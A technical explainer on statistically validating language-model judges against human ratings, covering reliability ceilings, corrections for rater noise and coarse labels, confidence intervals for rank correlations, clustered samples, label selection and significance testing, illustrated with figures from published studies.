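Even on a continuous scale, two people would give the same answer different scores. Classical test theory treats a rating as a true value plus a random error. The true value of an answer is the average rating it would get from an unlimited number of similar raters. Reliability, R, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between true values. If two raters are equally noisy and their errors are independent, their ratings correlate at R. The developer can therefore estimate reliability by having two people rate the same answers.

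Random errors affect a correlation in only one way. They are unrelated to the judge's scores, so they leave the covariance between judge and raters unchanged. But they increase the variance of the ratings from var(true) to var(true)/R, and a correlation divides by the square root of that variance. The same applies to random errors in the judge's scores. Charles Spearman derived the resulting formula in 1904:

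observed correlation = true correlation × √(R of the labels × R of the judge)

Suppose the labels in the running example have a reliability of 0.6 and the judge always gives the same answer the same score. A judge whose scores matched every true value would then have a correlation of √0.6 ≈ 0.77 with the labels. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.45 by 0.77 gives a corrected value of about 0.58. These formulas are derived for Pearson's r, so the results are approximate for ρ.

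Language-model judges are often noisy too. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that judges scored the same outputs inconsistently from run to run. If two runs of the judge correlate at 0.8, the ceiling falls to √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.69 and 0.45 corrects to 0.65. Whether to make this second correction depends on how the developer will use the judge. If the judge will score each answer only once, its noise is part of its performance. The correction only estimates the correlation that scores averaged over many runs could achieve.

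The corrected value needs its own confidence interval, because the reliability is also an estimate. Developers often collect second ratings for only a few items, as Au and Noronha did for 30 of their 152. If two raters correlate at 0.6 on 30 answers, the 95% interval for the reliability runs from about 0.31 to 0.79. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.45 by the square roots of those limits gives a range of 0.51 to 0.81, before counting the uncertainty in the 0.45. With second ratings for all 100 answers, the range would be 0.53 to 0.67. A corrected correlation can also exceed 1. For example, an observed 0.7 with an estimated reliability of 0.4 gives 1.11. The developer can get a usable interval by resampling the answers many times and recomputing both the correlation and the reliability each time.

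### Correcting for coarse labels and disagreement together

Multiplying the two ceilings counts some of the noise twice. In the running example, the product is 0.92 × 0.77 = 0.71, and dividing by it would raise the observed correlation from 0.45 to 0.63. Raters disagree most about answers near a boundary between two labels, where a slight difference of opinion becomes a whole step on the scale. The reliability of 0.6 is calculated from the three-level labels, so it already includes much of the effect of rounding.

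The size of the error is easy to calculate if latent quality is normally distributed. When two raters' three-level labels correlate at 0.6, a judge that ranked every answer by its true quality would reach a ρ of about 0.76. That is barely below the 0.77 limit from disagreement alone, and dividing by it corrects a ρ of 0.45 to 0.59. Coarseness lowers the maximum ρ by the full 8% only when raters agree perfectly, because then the scale causes every tie.

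A developer who prefers latent correlations has to use them for both the judge's correlation and the correlation between raters. Under the same assumptions, the polychoric correlation between the two raters is about 0.73. Dividing the judge's polyserial correlation by the square root of 0.73 gives 0.52/0.85 = 0.61. Dividing 0.52 by 0.77 instead would give 0.67, which is too high because the polyserial correlation excludes the effect of rounding and the reliability behind 0.77 includes it.

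### Which ceiling to compare a judge with

Many developers skip these formulas and compare the judge with people directly. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, a study of how describing a model affects users' opinions of it, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to score work that 162 participants had produced with a language model's help. They validated the judge on a subset and reported that it correlated with human raters about as well as the raters correlated with each other. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the judge was compared with individual raters or with their average.

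If one rating has reliability R, the average of k ratings has a reliability of kR/(1 + (k − 1)R). In the study by Li and colleagues, the average of all 12 people had a reliability of 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, which by this formula means about 0.65 for one person. If one rating has a reliability of 0.6, the usual comparisons give the following values:

| Ratings per answer | One rater against another | One rater against the average of the others | Faultless judge against the average of all |
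|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

When a developer compares a judge with the average of several people's ratings, the agreement between two raters is not an upper limit on the judge's score. If three people rate each answer and their ratings correlate with each other at 0.60, a faultless judge could reach a correlation of 0.90 with their average. A judge that reached only 0.60 against that average would appear to match human agreement. However, its correlation with the true values would be 0.66, which is clearly worse than a single rater's 0.77.

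Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, report the two more useful comparisons side by side. They asked 304 people how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given attribute, such as a chiseled jawline. They collected about 17 ratings for each combination of attribute and gender, then had 16 language models answer the same question. To estimate the "typical rater" level, they correlated each person's ratings with the average of the others' ratings and averaged the correlations. To estimate the ceiling for an ideal model, they took the square root of the reliability of the averaged rating.

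A developer can use the typical-rater level to check whether the judge could stand in for one person, and the ideal-model ceiling to see how much room for improvement is left. For women and non-binary people, the models' correlations were around or above the typical-rater level, but they may still have been below the ideal-model ceiling.

Ceilings can also change which results look worst. GPT-4o correlated with the average human ratings at 0.74 for women, 0.63 for men and 0.57 for non-binary people. But human raters also agreed least about non-binary people, so part of that low correlation reflects noise in the ratings. After accounting for the ceilings, Wan and colleagues conclude that the models as a group matched human ratings less well for men than for the other two categories.

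A judge can exceed even the ideal-model ceiling by luck in a finite sample, as they point out. More seriously, the formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. If all the raters prefer long answers, that preference raises their agreement, and the formula counts it as part of the true value. A judge with the same preference would score well, while one that correctly ignored length would not reach the ceiling. Reliability measures how repeatable the ratings are, and repeatable ratings can still be wrong.

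### Items people agree on and items they dispute

A ceiling for the whole dataset can hide large differences between its parts. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) separated items by how much people agreed on them in *Beyond Correlation*. One of their datasets was MNLI, in which five people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared the majority human label with the majority label from 20 runs of Claude 3 Sonnet. Their main statistic was Krippendorff's α (alpha), which measures agreement beyond chance among any number of raters.

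| MNLI items (matched set) | Share of items | α among people | α between human and judge majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Across all items, the judge seems to agree with people slightly better than people agree with each other, because of the disputed items. On items where everyone gave the same label, it agrees with people much less than they agree with each other.

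A simulation by Elangovan and colleagues shows that, with enough disputed items, even random labels can seem to match people better than people match each other. When two people answer a yes/no question differently, a random label must match one of them, so it agrees with people half the time on an item where they never agree with each other.

The gaps in the table exaggerate the contrast, though. Elangovan and colleagues selected the items by how much people agreed on them, so human agreement is necessarily 1.00 on the unanimous items and low on the disputed ones. A sixth person would also sometimes have disagreed with the other five. The judge chose a different label from all five people on 11% of the unanimous items, which is more informative than the gaps. Noise in the human labels can explain few of those cases, so they are the best place to look for the judge's real mistakes.

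With ordered labels, the choice of statistic also matters. For relevance in the SummEval news summaries, ρ between the human median and the judge Mistral Large 2 was 0.71 where all three experts agreed and 0.42 on the most disputed summaries. The attenuation formula predicts this pattern, since cleaner labels allow a higher correlation. For coherence, ρ hardly differed between the two groups (0.62 and 0.57), while α was lower on the unanimous summaries (0.35 against 0.55).

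The judge's use of the scale may explain the low α. Mistral gave no summary a 1 for coherence and almost none a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for over 24% of the summaries. Experts agreed most often at the ends of the scale, so many of the unanimous summaries have ratings that Mistral rarely or never gave. This narrower range of scores lowers α but need not lower ρ.

A developer with one rater per item might choose a different judge than a developer with several. On the summaries whose relevance was most disputed, Mistral had the highest ρ of three judges when compared with the experts' median rating (0.42, versus 0.36 for Claude 3 Sonnet). When the judges were compared with one expert, Sonnet came first with 0.22 and Mistral had 0.19. A lead of 0.03 is too small to mean much, but the drop from about 0.4 to 0.2 shows how much using one noisy label per item can lower a correlation.

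The same data show the benefit of finer judge scores. On summaries with unanimous relevance ratings, Sonnet's ρ was 0.49 when Elangovan and colleagues took the median of its 20 runs and 0.60 when they took the mean. The human median and mean are identical for these summaries, so the whole gain came from how the judge's runs were combined. A mean of 20 scores can take many more values than a median, and it breaks ties using information the median discards.

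Elangovan and colleagues propose an additional measure, binned Jensen–Shannon divergence, that doesn't rely on one correct label per item. They group items by their median human rating, then compare the distributions of human and judge ratings in each group. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and increases as they differ more. It would detect Mistral's avoidance of the extremes. But a judge could match the distribution in every group while giving high scores to the wrong items within it, so they recommend reporting the divergence with correlations for the agreed and disputed items.

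### Answers with more than one defensible rating

Sometimes a single rater would accept two different labels for the same answer. For example, a comment may be toxic if it is sincere and harmless if it is a joke, and the rater may be unable to tell which it is. The assumption so far, that disagreement between raters is noise around one true value, doesn't cover these cases. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what happens when the instructions force raters to choose one label anyway.

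A forced choice discards information about which labels a rater finds reasonable. Suppose two comments each get five votes for toxic and five for not toxic. For the first comment, half of the raters are sure it is toxic and the other half are sure it isn't. For the second, all ten think both labels are reasonable and pick one at random. The votes are identical, but a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic should treat the comments differently. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no analysis of forced choices can recover the full set of labels that raters would accept, unless the task tells raters exactly what to do when several labels fit.

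Forcing a choice between labels harms the validation of a judge when people and models resolve undecided cases differently. Suppose undecided people usually choose "not toxic" and an undecided judge usually chooses "toxic". Even if both would accept the same labels for every comment, their forced choices would often differ, and the judge would score poorly. Another judge that understood the comments less well might score higher because it also usually chose "not toxic" when undecided.

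Ordinary rater error is less of a problem when choosing between judges. Under the attenuation formula, it lowers every judge's correlation by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Simulations by Guerdan and colleagues support this. Rater errors usually affected the choice of judge less than the habits that people and models follow in forced choices, even when raters gave a wrong response 30% of the time.

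An alternative is to ask raters and judges to mark every label that could reasonably apply, then compare, for each item, the share of human raters who accept each label with the corresponding share for the judge. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by this new method. That is the largest loss found, and a typical loss may be much smaller.

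In an earlier version of the study, with eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by forced-choice agreement on a set of online comments rated for toxicity. When Guerdan and colleagues used sets of acceptable labels instead, Mistral Small came first, and Sonnet's decisions about which comments to filter matched the human ones 30% less well.

This reversal depends on an assumption. The original raters made only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what share of the raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They varied that share in a comparison of five judges on the same comments. At 0%, Sonnet's filtering decisions matched the human ones for 61% of comments and Mistral Small's for 6%. At 20%, Sonnet still led, by 68% to 52%. At 30%, Mistral Small led by 84% to 55%. We can't tell from forced choices alone which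 share is right, so the example is better evidence that the ranking is uncertain than that Mistral Small is the better judge.

A developer collecting new labels can avoid the problem with a small change to the instructions. They can add an option such as "maybe" for items where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, or let raters mark more than one label. In the simulations, judges chosen using one rating per item with these instructions were as good as those chosen using three ratings per item without them. For the labels poor, fair and good, raters could mark both "fair" and "good" when they would accept either. The developer could then also count how many of the 1,850 tied pairs involve answers on a boundary.

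## How uncertain a correlation from about 100 items is

The ceilings and corrections above treat the judge's ρ of 0.45 as exact, but another 100 answers from the same pool would have given a somewhat different value. The usual 95% confidence interval for ρ is about 0.27 to 0.60, so the judge's scores may be only loosely related to the human labels, or the judge may be as good as several of the published ones listed earlier.

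### Building the interval

The simplest interval would extend equally far on both sides of 0.45. This works badly for correlations because they cannot exceed 1. If the true value is 0.9, a sample can miss it by a lot on the low side but only by a little on the high side. Fisher's transformation solves this by stretching the scale so that it has no upper or lower limit. Estimates on the stretched scale are close to normally distributed, so an equal margin on both sides works well. For the running example there are four steps:

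1. Transform the correlation: z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) = ½ ln(1.45/0.55) = 0.485.
2. Calculate the variance of z: (1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3) = 1.101/97 = 0.01135. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.107.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.276 to 0.694.
4. Transform both limits back with ρ = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1), which gives 0.27 and 0.60.

The variance formula in the second step comes from *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations* (Bonett and Wright, 2000). For Pearson's r on normally distributed data, the variance is 1/(n − 3), and the term ρ²/2 adjusts it for ranks. Two older formulas adjust it differently. Fieller, Hartley and Pearson (1957) used 1.06/(n − 3), and Caruso and Cliff (1997) added a term that grows with z. In the running example, all three formulas give an interval of 0.27 to 0.60.

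The table shows Bonett and Wright's interval for other correlations and sample sizes. The last two columns give the number of items needed for an interval with a total width of 0.2 or 0.1.

| ρ | n = 30 | n = 100 | n = 300 | n = 1,000 | n for width 0.2 | n for width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.08 to 0.60 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.19 to 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.36 | 334 | 1,331 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 to 0.74 | 0.33 to 0.64 | 0.40 to 0.58 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 246 | 975 |
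| 0.7 | 0.42 to 0.86 | 0.57 to 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.76 | 0.66 to 0.73 | 129 | 503 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 to 0.96 | 0.84 to 0.94 | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.89 to 0.91 | 27 | 86 |

Halving the width takes about four times as many items. In the running example, the interval is 0.33 wide. The developer would need about 271 labelled answers for a width of 0.2 and about 1,079 for a width of 0.1. For a width w, a good approximation is

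n ≈ 3 + 15.4 × (1 − ρ²)² × (1 + ρ²/2) / w²

The factor 1 − ρ² is the slope of the back-transformation, which compresses the scale near 1. Weak correlations therefore need the most items. Since the developer does not know ρ before collecting labels, planning with the lowest plausible value is safest.

The correction in the previous section can also be applied to the limits of these intervals. If the labels have a reliability of 0.6, dividing both limits by 0.77 gives an interval from 0.35 to 0.77 for the corrected correlation. This interval does not account for uncertainty in the reliability.

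Intervals for Kendall's τ are narrower than those for ρ, but τ is not more precise. If 100 untied judge scores have no relation to the human ones, the standard error is about 0.10 for ρ and 0.067 for τ. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, note that in large samples of this kind ρ is also 1.5 times as large as τ, so the two statistics contain the same information on different scales.

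### Coverage with coarse labels

The variance formulas were designed for normally distributed data, and three-level labels cannot be normally distributed. Statisticians test an interval by drawing many samples from a population with a known correlation and computing the share of samples whose interval contains that correlation. This share is called the interval's coverage, and it should be 95% for a 95% interval.

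Woods (2007) ran such a test on real data with four or five categories per variable and samples of 25 to 100. Ruscio (2008), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Spearman’s Rank Correlation with Ordinal Data*, reports the corrected results. Bonett and Wright's formula did slightly better than the two older ones, but coverage fell below 90% in many conditions, and was lowest when the correlation was high.

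Ruscio then compared the formulas with the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error from the data themselves. To use it, the developer treats the 100 labelled answers as the whole pool and draws 100 answers from it at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some answers appear several times, and about 37 never appear. Each answer keeps its own label and judge score, because shuffling the two separately would destroy the correlation. The developer computes ρ for the new set, repeats the procedure 2,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

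Ruscio used a refined version, the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, which moves the two cut-off points. How far they move depends on how many of the 2,000 correlations fall below the original, and on how unevenly ρ changes when the program leaves out one item at a time. In one example, a sample of 50 had a ρ of 0.72 although the true value was 0.50. The formula gave 0.53 to 0.85 and the simple bootstrap 0.53 to 0.86, so both excluded the true value. The BCa interval, 0.49 to 0.84, just included it.

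A single sample shows little, so Ruscio drew 1,000 samples for each of 176 combinations of label distribution, correlation, number of categories and sample size (25 to 200). Because 1,000 samples only estimate coverage, Ruscio counted anything from 93.65% to 96.35% as consistent with 95%.

| Labels | Combinations | Bootstrap: too low / consistent / too high | Bonett and Wright: too low / consistent / too high |
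|---|---|---|---|
| Woods's data, mostly asymmetric | 32 | 3 / 28 / 1 | 10 / 17 / 5 |
| Asymmetric | 48 | 2 / 44 / 2 | 19 / 27 / 2 |
| Symmetric, most in the middle | 48 | 3 / 41 / 4 | 4 / 25 / 19 |
| Uniform | 48 | 0 / 45 / 3 | 0 / 29 / 19 |
| All | 176 | 8 / 158 / 10 | 33 / 98 / 45 |

The bootstrap's coverage was consistent with 95% in 90% of the combinations, compared with 56% for Bonett and Wright's formula and 64% and 67% for the older formulas. When the coverage of Bonett and Wright's formula was not consistent with 95%, it was usually too high for symmetric or uniform labels, which only means that the intervals were wider than necessary. For asymmetric labels, the intervals were usually too narrow, which is the more harmful error.

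The running example's labels are asymmetric, and for such labels Ruscio found the formulas satisfactory until the correlation reached about 0.5, so 0.45 is close to the limit. Ruscio recommends the BCa bootstrap for samples of at least 50, because its coverage was sometimes erratic at 25. However, both variables always had four or five levels, so the results do not directly cover three-level labels or a judge with fine-grained scores. Ruscio expected the formulas to do worse with fewer levels.

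### Rare labels and a few influential answers

Bonett and Wright's formula can give an interval that is much too narrow when many answers are tied. Suppose people call 10 of 100 answers good, the judge also calls 10 good, and seven answers are in both groups. Then ρ is 0.67, and the formula gives an interval from 0.53 to 0.77. An interval that accounts for the ties runs from 0.34 to 0.85. The correlation depends almost entirely on the 13 answers that the judge or the people called good, but the formula treats all 100 as equally informative.

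The wider interval uses the method of Pohle and colleagues, who derived large-sample intervals that remain valid with ties. Their method estimates how much each answer raises or lowers the correlation, then averages the squares of these amounts and divides by n to get the correlation's variance. In their simulations with independent items, coverage was close to the intended level for both continuous and tied data. It sometimes fell short when the correlation was strong, but less so with Fisher's transformation. They provide an R package for the method.

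The two methods can agree closely when the correlation is weaker and no label is rare. Pohle and colleagues analysed counts of two plant species in 100 rain forest plots, and the counts contain many ties. Spearman's ρ with average ranks was 0.222. Their 90% interval ran from 0.056 to 0.376, and Bonett and Wright's formula gives 0.057 to 0.376. In the running example with judge scores rounded to three levels, ρ is 0.41 and both methods give a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.57.

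The pulls also show which answers contribute most to the uncertainty. In that three-level table, the judge scored four poor answers high and four good answers low. These eight answers account for 46% of the variance of ρ, and each lowers ρ by about 0.02. A sample with four more or four fewer of them would have given a clearly different correlation. Such answers are worth rereading in case the label or the score is a mistake.

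Bootstrap intervals can also be misleading when a label is rare. With 20 good answers out of 100, most resamples contain between 12 and 28 good answers. With only three, about 5% of resamples contain no good answers, and the rest reuse the same three judge scores. If the judge scored all three above every other answer, the good answers will rank highest in every resample that includes any of them, so the interval cannot reflect the chance that the judge would have scored a fourth good answer lower.

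Very small samples make bootstrap intervals unreliable even when no label is rare. *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) tested several kinds of bootstrap on simulated counts. With ten items and true correlations up to 0.5, almost every method gave 95% intervals for ρ with an average width above 1. The studentised bootstrap came close to the intended coverage only with about 50 items or more.

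Recent warnings against the bootstrap in small AI evaluations concern averages and differences between averages, so they do not establish whether it is reliable for correlations. A developer can compute both the bootstrap interval and the one from Pohle and colleagues. If the two differ noticeably, the sample is probably too small, or one of its labels too rare, for either to be reliable.

### Why 100 ratings may not be 100 independent items

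All the intervals so far assume that the answers are independent. Validation sets often break this assumption because they include several answers to the same prompt or from the same model. If a judge misunderstands a prompt, it will probably misjudge every answer to it. Five answers to that prompt then give the developer less information about the judge than five answers to different prompts.

For example, the 40 observations in Ozturk Birim and colleagues' study of managerial decisions cover only ten decisions. For the study's ρ of 0.715, Bonett and Wright's formula with n = 40 gives an interval from 0.49 to 0.85. If the four ratings of each decision carried no more information than one rating, n would be 10 and the interval would run from 0.07 to 0.94. The appropriate interval is probably between these two, but the published correlation alone is not enough to determine where.

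A standard approximation from survey statistics shows what matters. If each prompt has m answers, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

where c measures how similar the answers to one prompt are. For a correlation, c has to describe the similarity of their pulls on ρ, not of their scores. Suppose the 100 answers in the running example came from five models answering 20 prompts, with c = 0.2. The effective sample size would be 100/1.8, or about 56, and the interval would widen from 0.27–0.60 to 0.20–0.65.

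If the judge's errors are unrelated within a prompt, average scores can differ greatly between prompts without much loss of information. But a developer cannot assume that the errors are unrelated, and 20 prompts are too few to estimate c precisely. It is better to collect one answer from each of 100 prompts than five from each of 20, unless the aim is to compare answers to the same prompt.

Raters create another kind of dependence. If one person labels all 100 answers, the interval describes how well the judge would agree with that person on new answers. The judge might agree consistently more or less with a second person. The two researchers in the study by Hossain and colleagues gave similar results (ρ = 0.601 and 0.564), but two people are too few to estimate how much raters in general differ. Bootstrapping the raters can't fix this, because with only two, half of all resamples contain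 the same person twice.

### Resampling prompts, systems or both

The bootstrap can take account of shared prompts and models if it resamples whole groups of answers. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, studied how to do this for automatic scores of news summaries. They arranged the scores in a grid, with a row for each summarisation system and a column for each input, meaning an article or set of articles to summarise. There are three ways to resample such a grid:

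- Resampling inputs keeps all the systems. The interval then describes how the correlation for these particular systems would vary with new inputs.
- Resampling systems keeps all the inputs, so the interval describes new systems on the same inputs.
- Resampling both covers new systems on new inputs.

The same choice applies to LLM judges, with prompts in place of news articles. A developer who will only compare the same five models can resample prompts, keeping all five answers to each prompt together. If the developer also wants to use the judge on future models, they need to resample models as well.

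To compare the methods, Deutsch and colleagues randomly split the systems and inputs of each dataset in half. They computed a 95% interval from one half, checked whether it contained the correlation from the other, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives their results for the system-level Pearson correlation of QAEval, a metric that scores a summary by whether it answers questions about a reference text.

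| Method | TAC 2008 (58 systems) | SummEval (16 systems) | REALSumm (25 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling inputs | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Resampling systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Resampling both | 82% | 98% | 94% |
| Fisher's transformation | 72% | 87% | 85% |

They regard 95% as the ideal result and recommend resampling both inputs and systems. But that target is too strict for an ordinary confidence interval, because the correlation from the other half has its own sampling error. With two independent samples of equal size, a correct 95% interval contains the other sample's correlation only about 83% of the time. Judged against 83%, resampling inputs alone gives intervals clearly too narrow, while resampling systems alone gives intervals of nearly the right width. Resampling both is still the best choice for a developer who wants a range that will probably contain the correlation measured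 on the next set of systems.

The resulting intervals were very wide. For ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary, the interval for the system-level τ on SummEval ran from −0.09 to 0.84. According to Deutsch and colleagues, this means ROUGE-2 could order anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs wrongly. The interval was this wide even though SummEval has human ratings of 1,600 summaries, 100 from each of 16 systems. On TAC 2008, which has 58 systems but only 48 inputs, the interval was narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74.

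A later paper, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022), cites the same ROUGE-2 interval and suggests a way to narrow such intervals. Researchers usually average the automatic scores over the same 100 articles that people rated. Because automatic scores are easy to compute, the team averaged them over all 11,490 articles in the test set and kept the human averages as they were. This removed about 99% of the variance in the systems' automatic scores. When they resampled inputs, the intervals for the system-level correlation became 51% narrower on average on SummEval and 16% narrower on REALSumm.

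A developer with an LLM judge can do the same by running it on every available answer when comparing models. But this does not reduce the noise in the human averages, which remained large in both datasets, or the uncertainty from having few systems. It also does not help with an item-level correlation, because each judge score then needs a human label.

More human labels reduce some of the remaining noise. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* that human evaluations of summaries typically used 50 to 100 items. They collected ratings for 500 test articles in each of three datasets, with 8 to 12 systems per dataset. Larger samples narrowed the intervals for system-level correlations, but the intervals were still wide.

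### Choosing which items to label

If labels are expensive, a developer may want to choose the most informative answers instead of drawing them at random, but a poor choice can change the correlation. REALSumm's summaries were selected to cover a range of automatic scores, while SummEval's were a random sample. Metrics generally had higher correlations and narrower intervals on REALSumm. Deutsch and colleagues attribute this to the selection, since a mixture of very good and very bad summaries is easier to rank. They consider SummEval more representative.

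Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, look for a subset on which the judge's correlation is typical of the whole pool. They cannot calculate its correlation with people before collecting labels, so they use other language models as substitutes. The method has four steps:

1. The judge and several other models score every item in the pool.
2. A program calculates the judge's correlation with each of the other models across the whole pool and averages the results.
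3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size the developer can afford and calculates the same average for each.
4. People label the subset whose average is closest to that of the whole pool, and the developer reports the judge's correlation with their labels.

The team tested the method on 15 sets of human ratings, with each of five language models as the judge. They limited each dataset to 300 items and treated the correlation on all 300 as the true value. With 5 to 50 labels, the average error across four statistics was 18.7% lower than with random subsets, and for Spearman's ρ it was 21% lower. On average, the method needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error. In one medical dataset, 25 labels estimated the intraclass correlation as well as 50 random ones. At five minutes per label and $500 an hour, that would save about $1,042.

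The benefit in any one study is much less certain. The method's average error was lower than random choice's in 84% of comparisons, but in single trials it came closer to the true value only 53.8% of the time. At 50 labels, the largest budget tested, it came closer just under 50% of the time on average across the four statistics, and 52.8% of the time for ρ. The method probably helps mainly by avoiding unusually unrepresentative subsets, which are less common in larger samples. A developer who can collect 100 labels should therefore expect a smaller saving than the headline figure.

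Metric Match also assumes that if the judge's agreement with other models is typical on a subset, its agreement with people is typical there too. This can fail if the models share a bias. If they all prefer long answers, for example, their agreement is little help in finding a subset that would reveal the judge's disagreements with people. Unell and colleagues suspect that their method did worse than random choice on some datasets because this assumption failed, and their own checks support this.

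*Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, an earlier paper by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, tested seven other ways of selecting items. At best, they improved the precision of the estimated intraclass correlation by 41% over random choice. The paper also derived a bound on how many human labels are needed to estimate that statistic.

Metric Match aims to improve the estimate and does not supply a confidence interval. The formulas and bootstraps above assume random sampling, so they do not describe the error of a subset chosen by Metric Match. An ordinary interval will tend to be wider than necessary if Metric Match's own assumption holds, but may be too narrow if it fails. A developer who needs a dependable interval should draw the items at random.

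## What a significance test of a correlation shows

The usual test of the judge in the running example gives a p-value of about 3 in a million. This is evidence that the judge's scores have some relation to the human labels, but it doesn't show that the judge is good. The confidence interval for the same correlation puts the plausible strength of that relation between 0.27 and 0.60.

### The null hypothesis of no relation

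A significance test checks the data against a claim called the null hypothesis. For a correlation, this is nearly always that the true ρ is 0, so the judge's scores don't help predict the human labels. If that were true, every way of matching the 100 scores to the 100 labels would be equally likely. With n answers, ρ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) across these matchings. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than about 1.96 standard deviations from 0. The threshold is 1.96/√99, or about 0.20, for 100 answers and 0.31 for 40.

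Ties do not affect this standard deviation, so coarse labels leave the significance threshold unchanged, even though they lower the highest ρ a judge can reach.

A judge that only just passes the test is a poor one. In the running example, a ρ of 0.20 would mean that the judge correctly orders about 60% of the pairs with different labels, compared with 50% by chance. The null hypothesis is also implausible, because any judge that gives low scores to empty or garbled answers has a true ρ above 0, and with enough labels the test will detect it.

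The p-value depends on the sample size as much as on the correlation. Each row of the last column below has roughly the same p-value as the running example:

| Answers | Smallest significant ρ | ρ with a p-value of about 3 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 300 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The true correlation can also be weak even when the p-value is tiny. If the developer tests the observed 0.45 against a true value of 0.3 instead of 0, the p-value is about 0.09, so the data are compatible with 0.3. A judge whose true ρ was 0.3 would pass the usual test against 0 in about 86% of samples of 100 answers. Deutsch and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work on summary metrics, in which some researchers reported only that a correlation differed significantly from 0. Such a result does not measure how strong the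 correlation is or allow a comparison between metrics.

The test is more useful in very small samples, where chance can produce a large correlation. With ten untied items, ρ has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. In the study by Ozturk Birim and colleagues, the lowest correlation across the ten managerial decisions was 0.530, which is below that threshold.

### Where words such as "strong" come from

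Researchers often describe correlations with words such as "moderate" or "strong", but they use several incompatible scales. Jacob Cohen's 1988 handbook on statistical power calls correlations of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. Cohen meant these values as a fallback for researchers planning a sample size without better information about their field. James Evans's 1996 statistics textbook calls 0.40 to 0.59 moderate, 0.60 to 0.79 strong and anything higher very strong. A textbook by Hinkle, Wiersma and Jurs calls 0.30 to 0.50 low. The running example's 0.45 is therefore medium, moderate or low, depending on the book.

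Many researchers interpret Cohen's κ using the bands that Landis and Koch published in 1977, in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. Landis and Koch described the divisions as arbitrary.

These scales are a poor fit for judges. Cohen designed his for behavioural research, where a correlation typically connects two different things, such as a personality trait and a later action. A judge and a human rater are supposed to measure the same thing, so a correlation that would be large between a trait and an action can be disappointing here. The bands also don't account for the ceiling on the correlation, which depends on the share of answers given each label. With 100 answers, the interval is often wider than a band. On Evans's scale, the interval in the running example extends from weak to the edge of strong.

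### Testing against a useful minimum

A developer can replace the null hypothesis of 0 with the lowest correlation that would make the judge worth using. That minimum depends on the use, and the developer should fix it before seeing the results. The simplest test is to check whether the whole 95% interval lies above the minimum. With Bonett and Wright's formula, the observed ρ has to be at least this high:

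| Minimum for the true ρ | 40 answers | 100 answers | 300 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

With 100 answers, the developer needs an observed ρ of about 0.73 to show that a judge's true ρ is above 0.6. The observed ρ in the running example is below even the 0.48 needed to show that the true ρ is above 0.3.

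If the judge's true ρ were exactly 0.73, the observed value would fall below the requirement about half the time because of sampling error. For an 80% chance of passing the test with 100 answers, the true ρ would have to be about 0.77. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a judge is below the minimum, particularly if the observed value is close to the requirement.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence

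Instead of choosing a minimum correlation, a developer can compare the judge with a person doing the same job. If the difference between them isn't significant, that doesn't show that the judge is as good as the person, because a difference is less likely to be significant in a smaller sample. With 15 answers, almost no difference is significant, so almost any judge would appear to match a person.

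A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by taking as its null hypothesis that the judge is worse than a person by more than a stated margin. The judge passes only if the data reject this hypothesis, so a small sample makes passing harder. Medical researchers use the same design to show that a cheaper or safer drug is not much less effective than the standard one.

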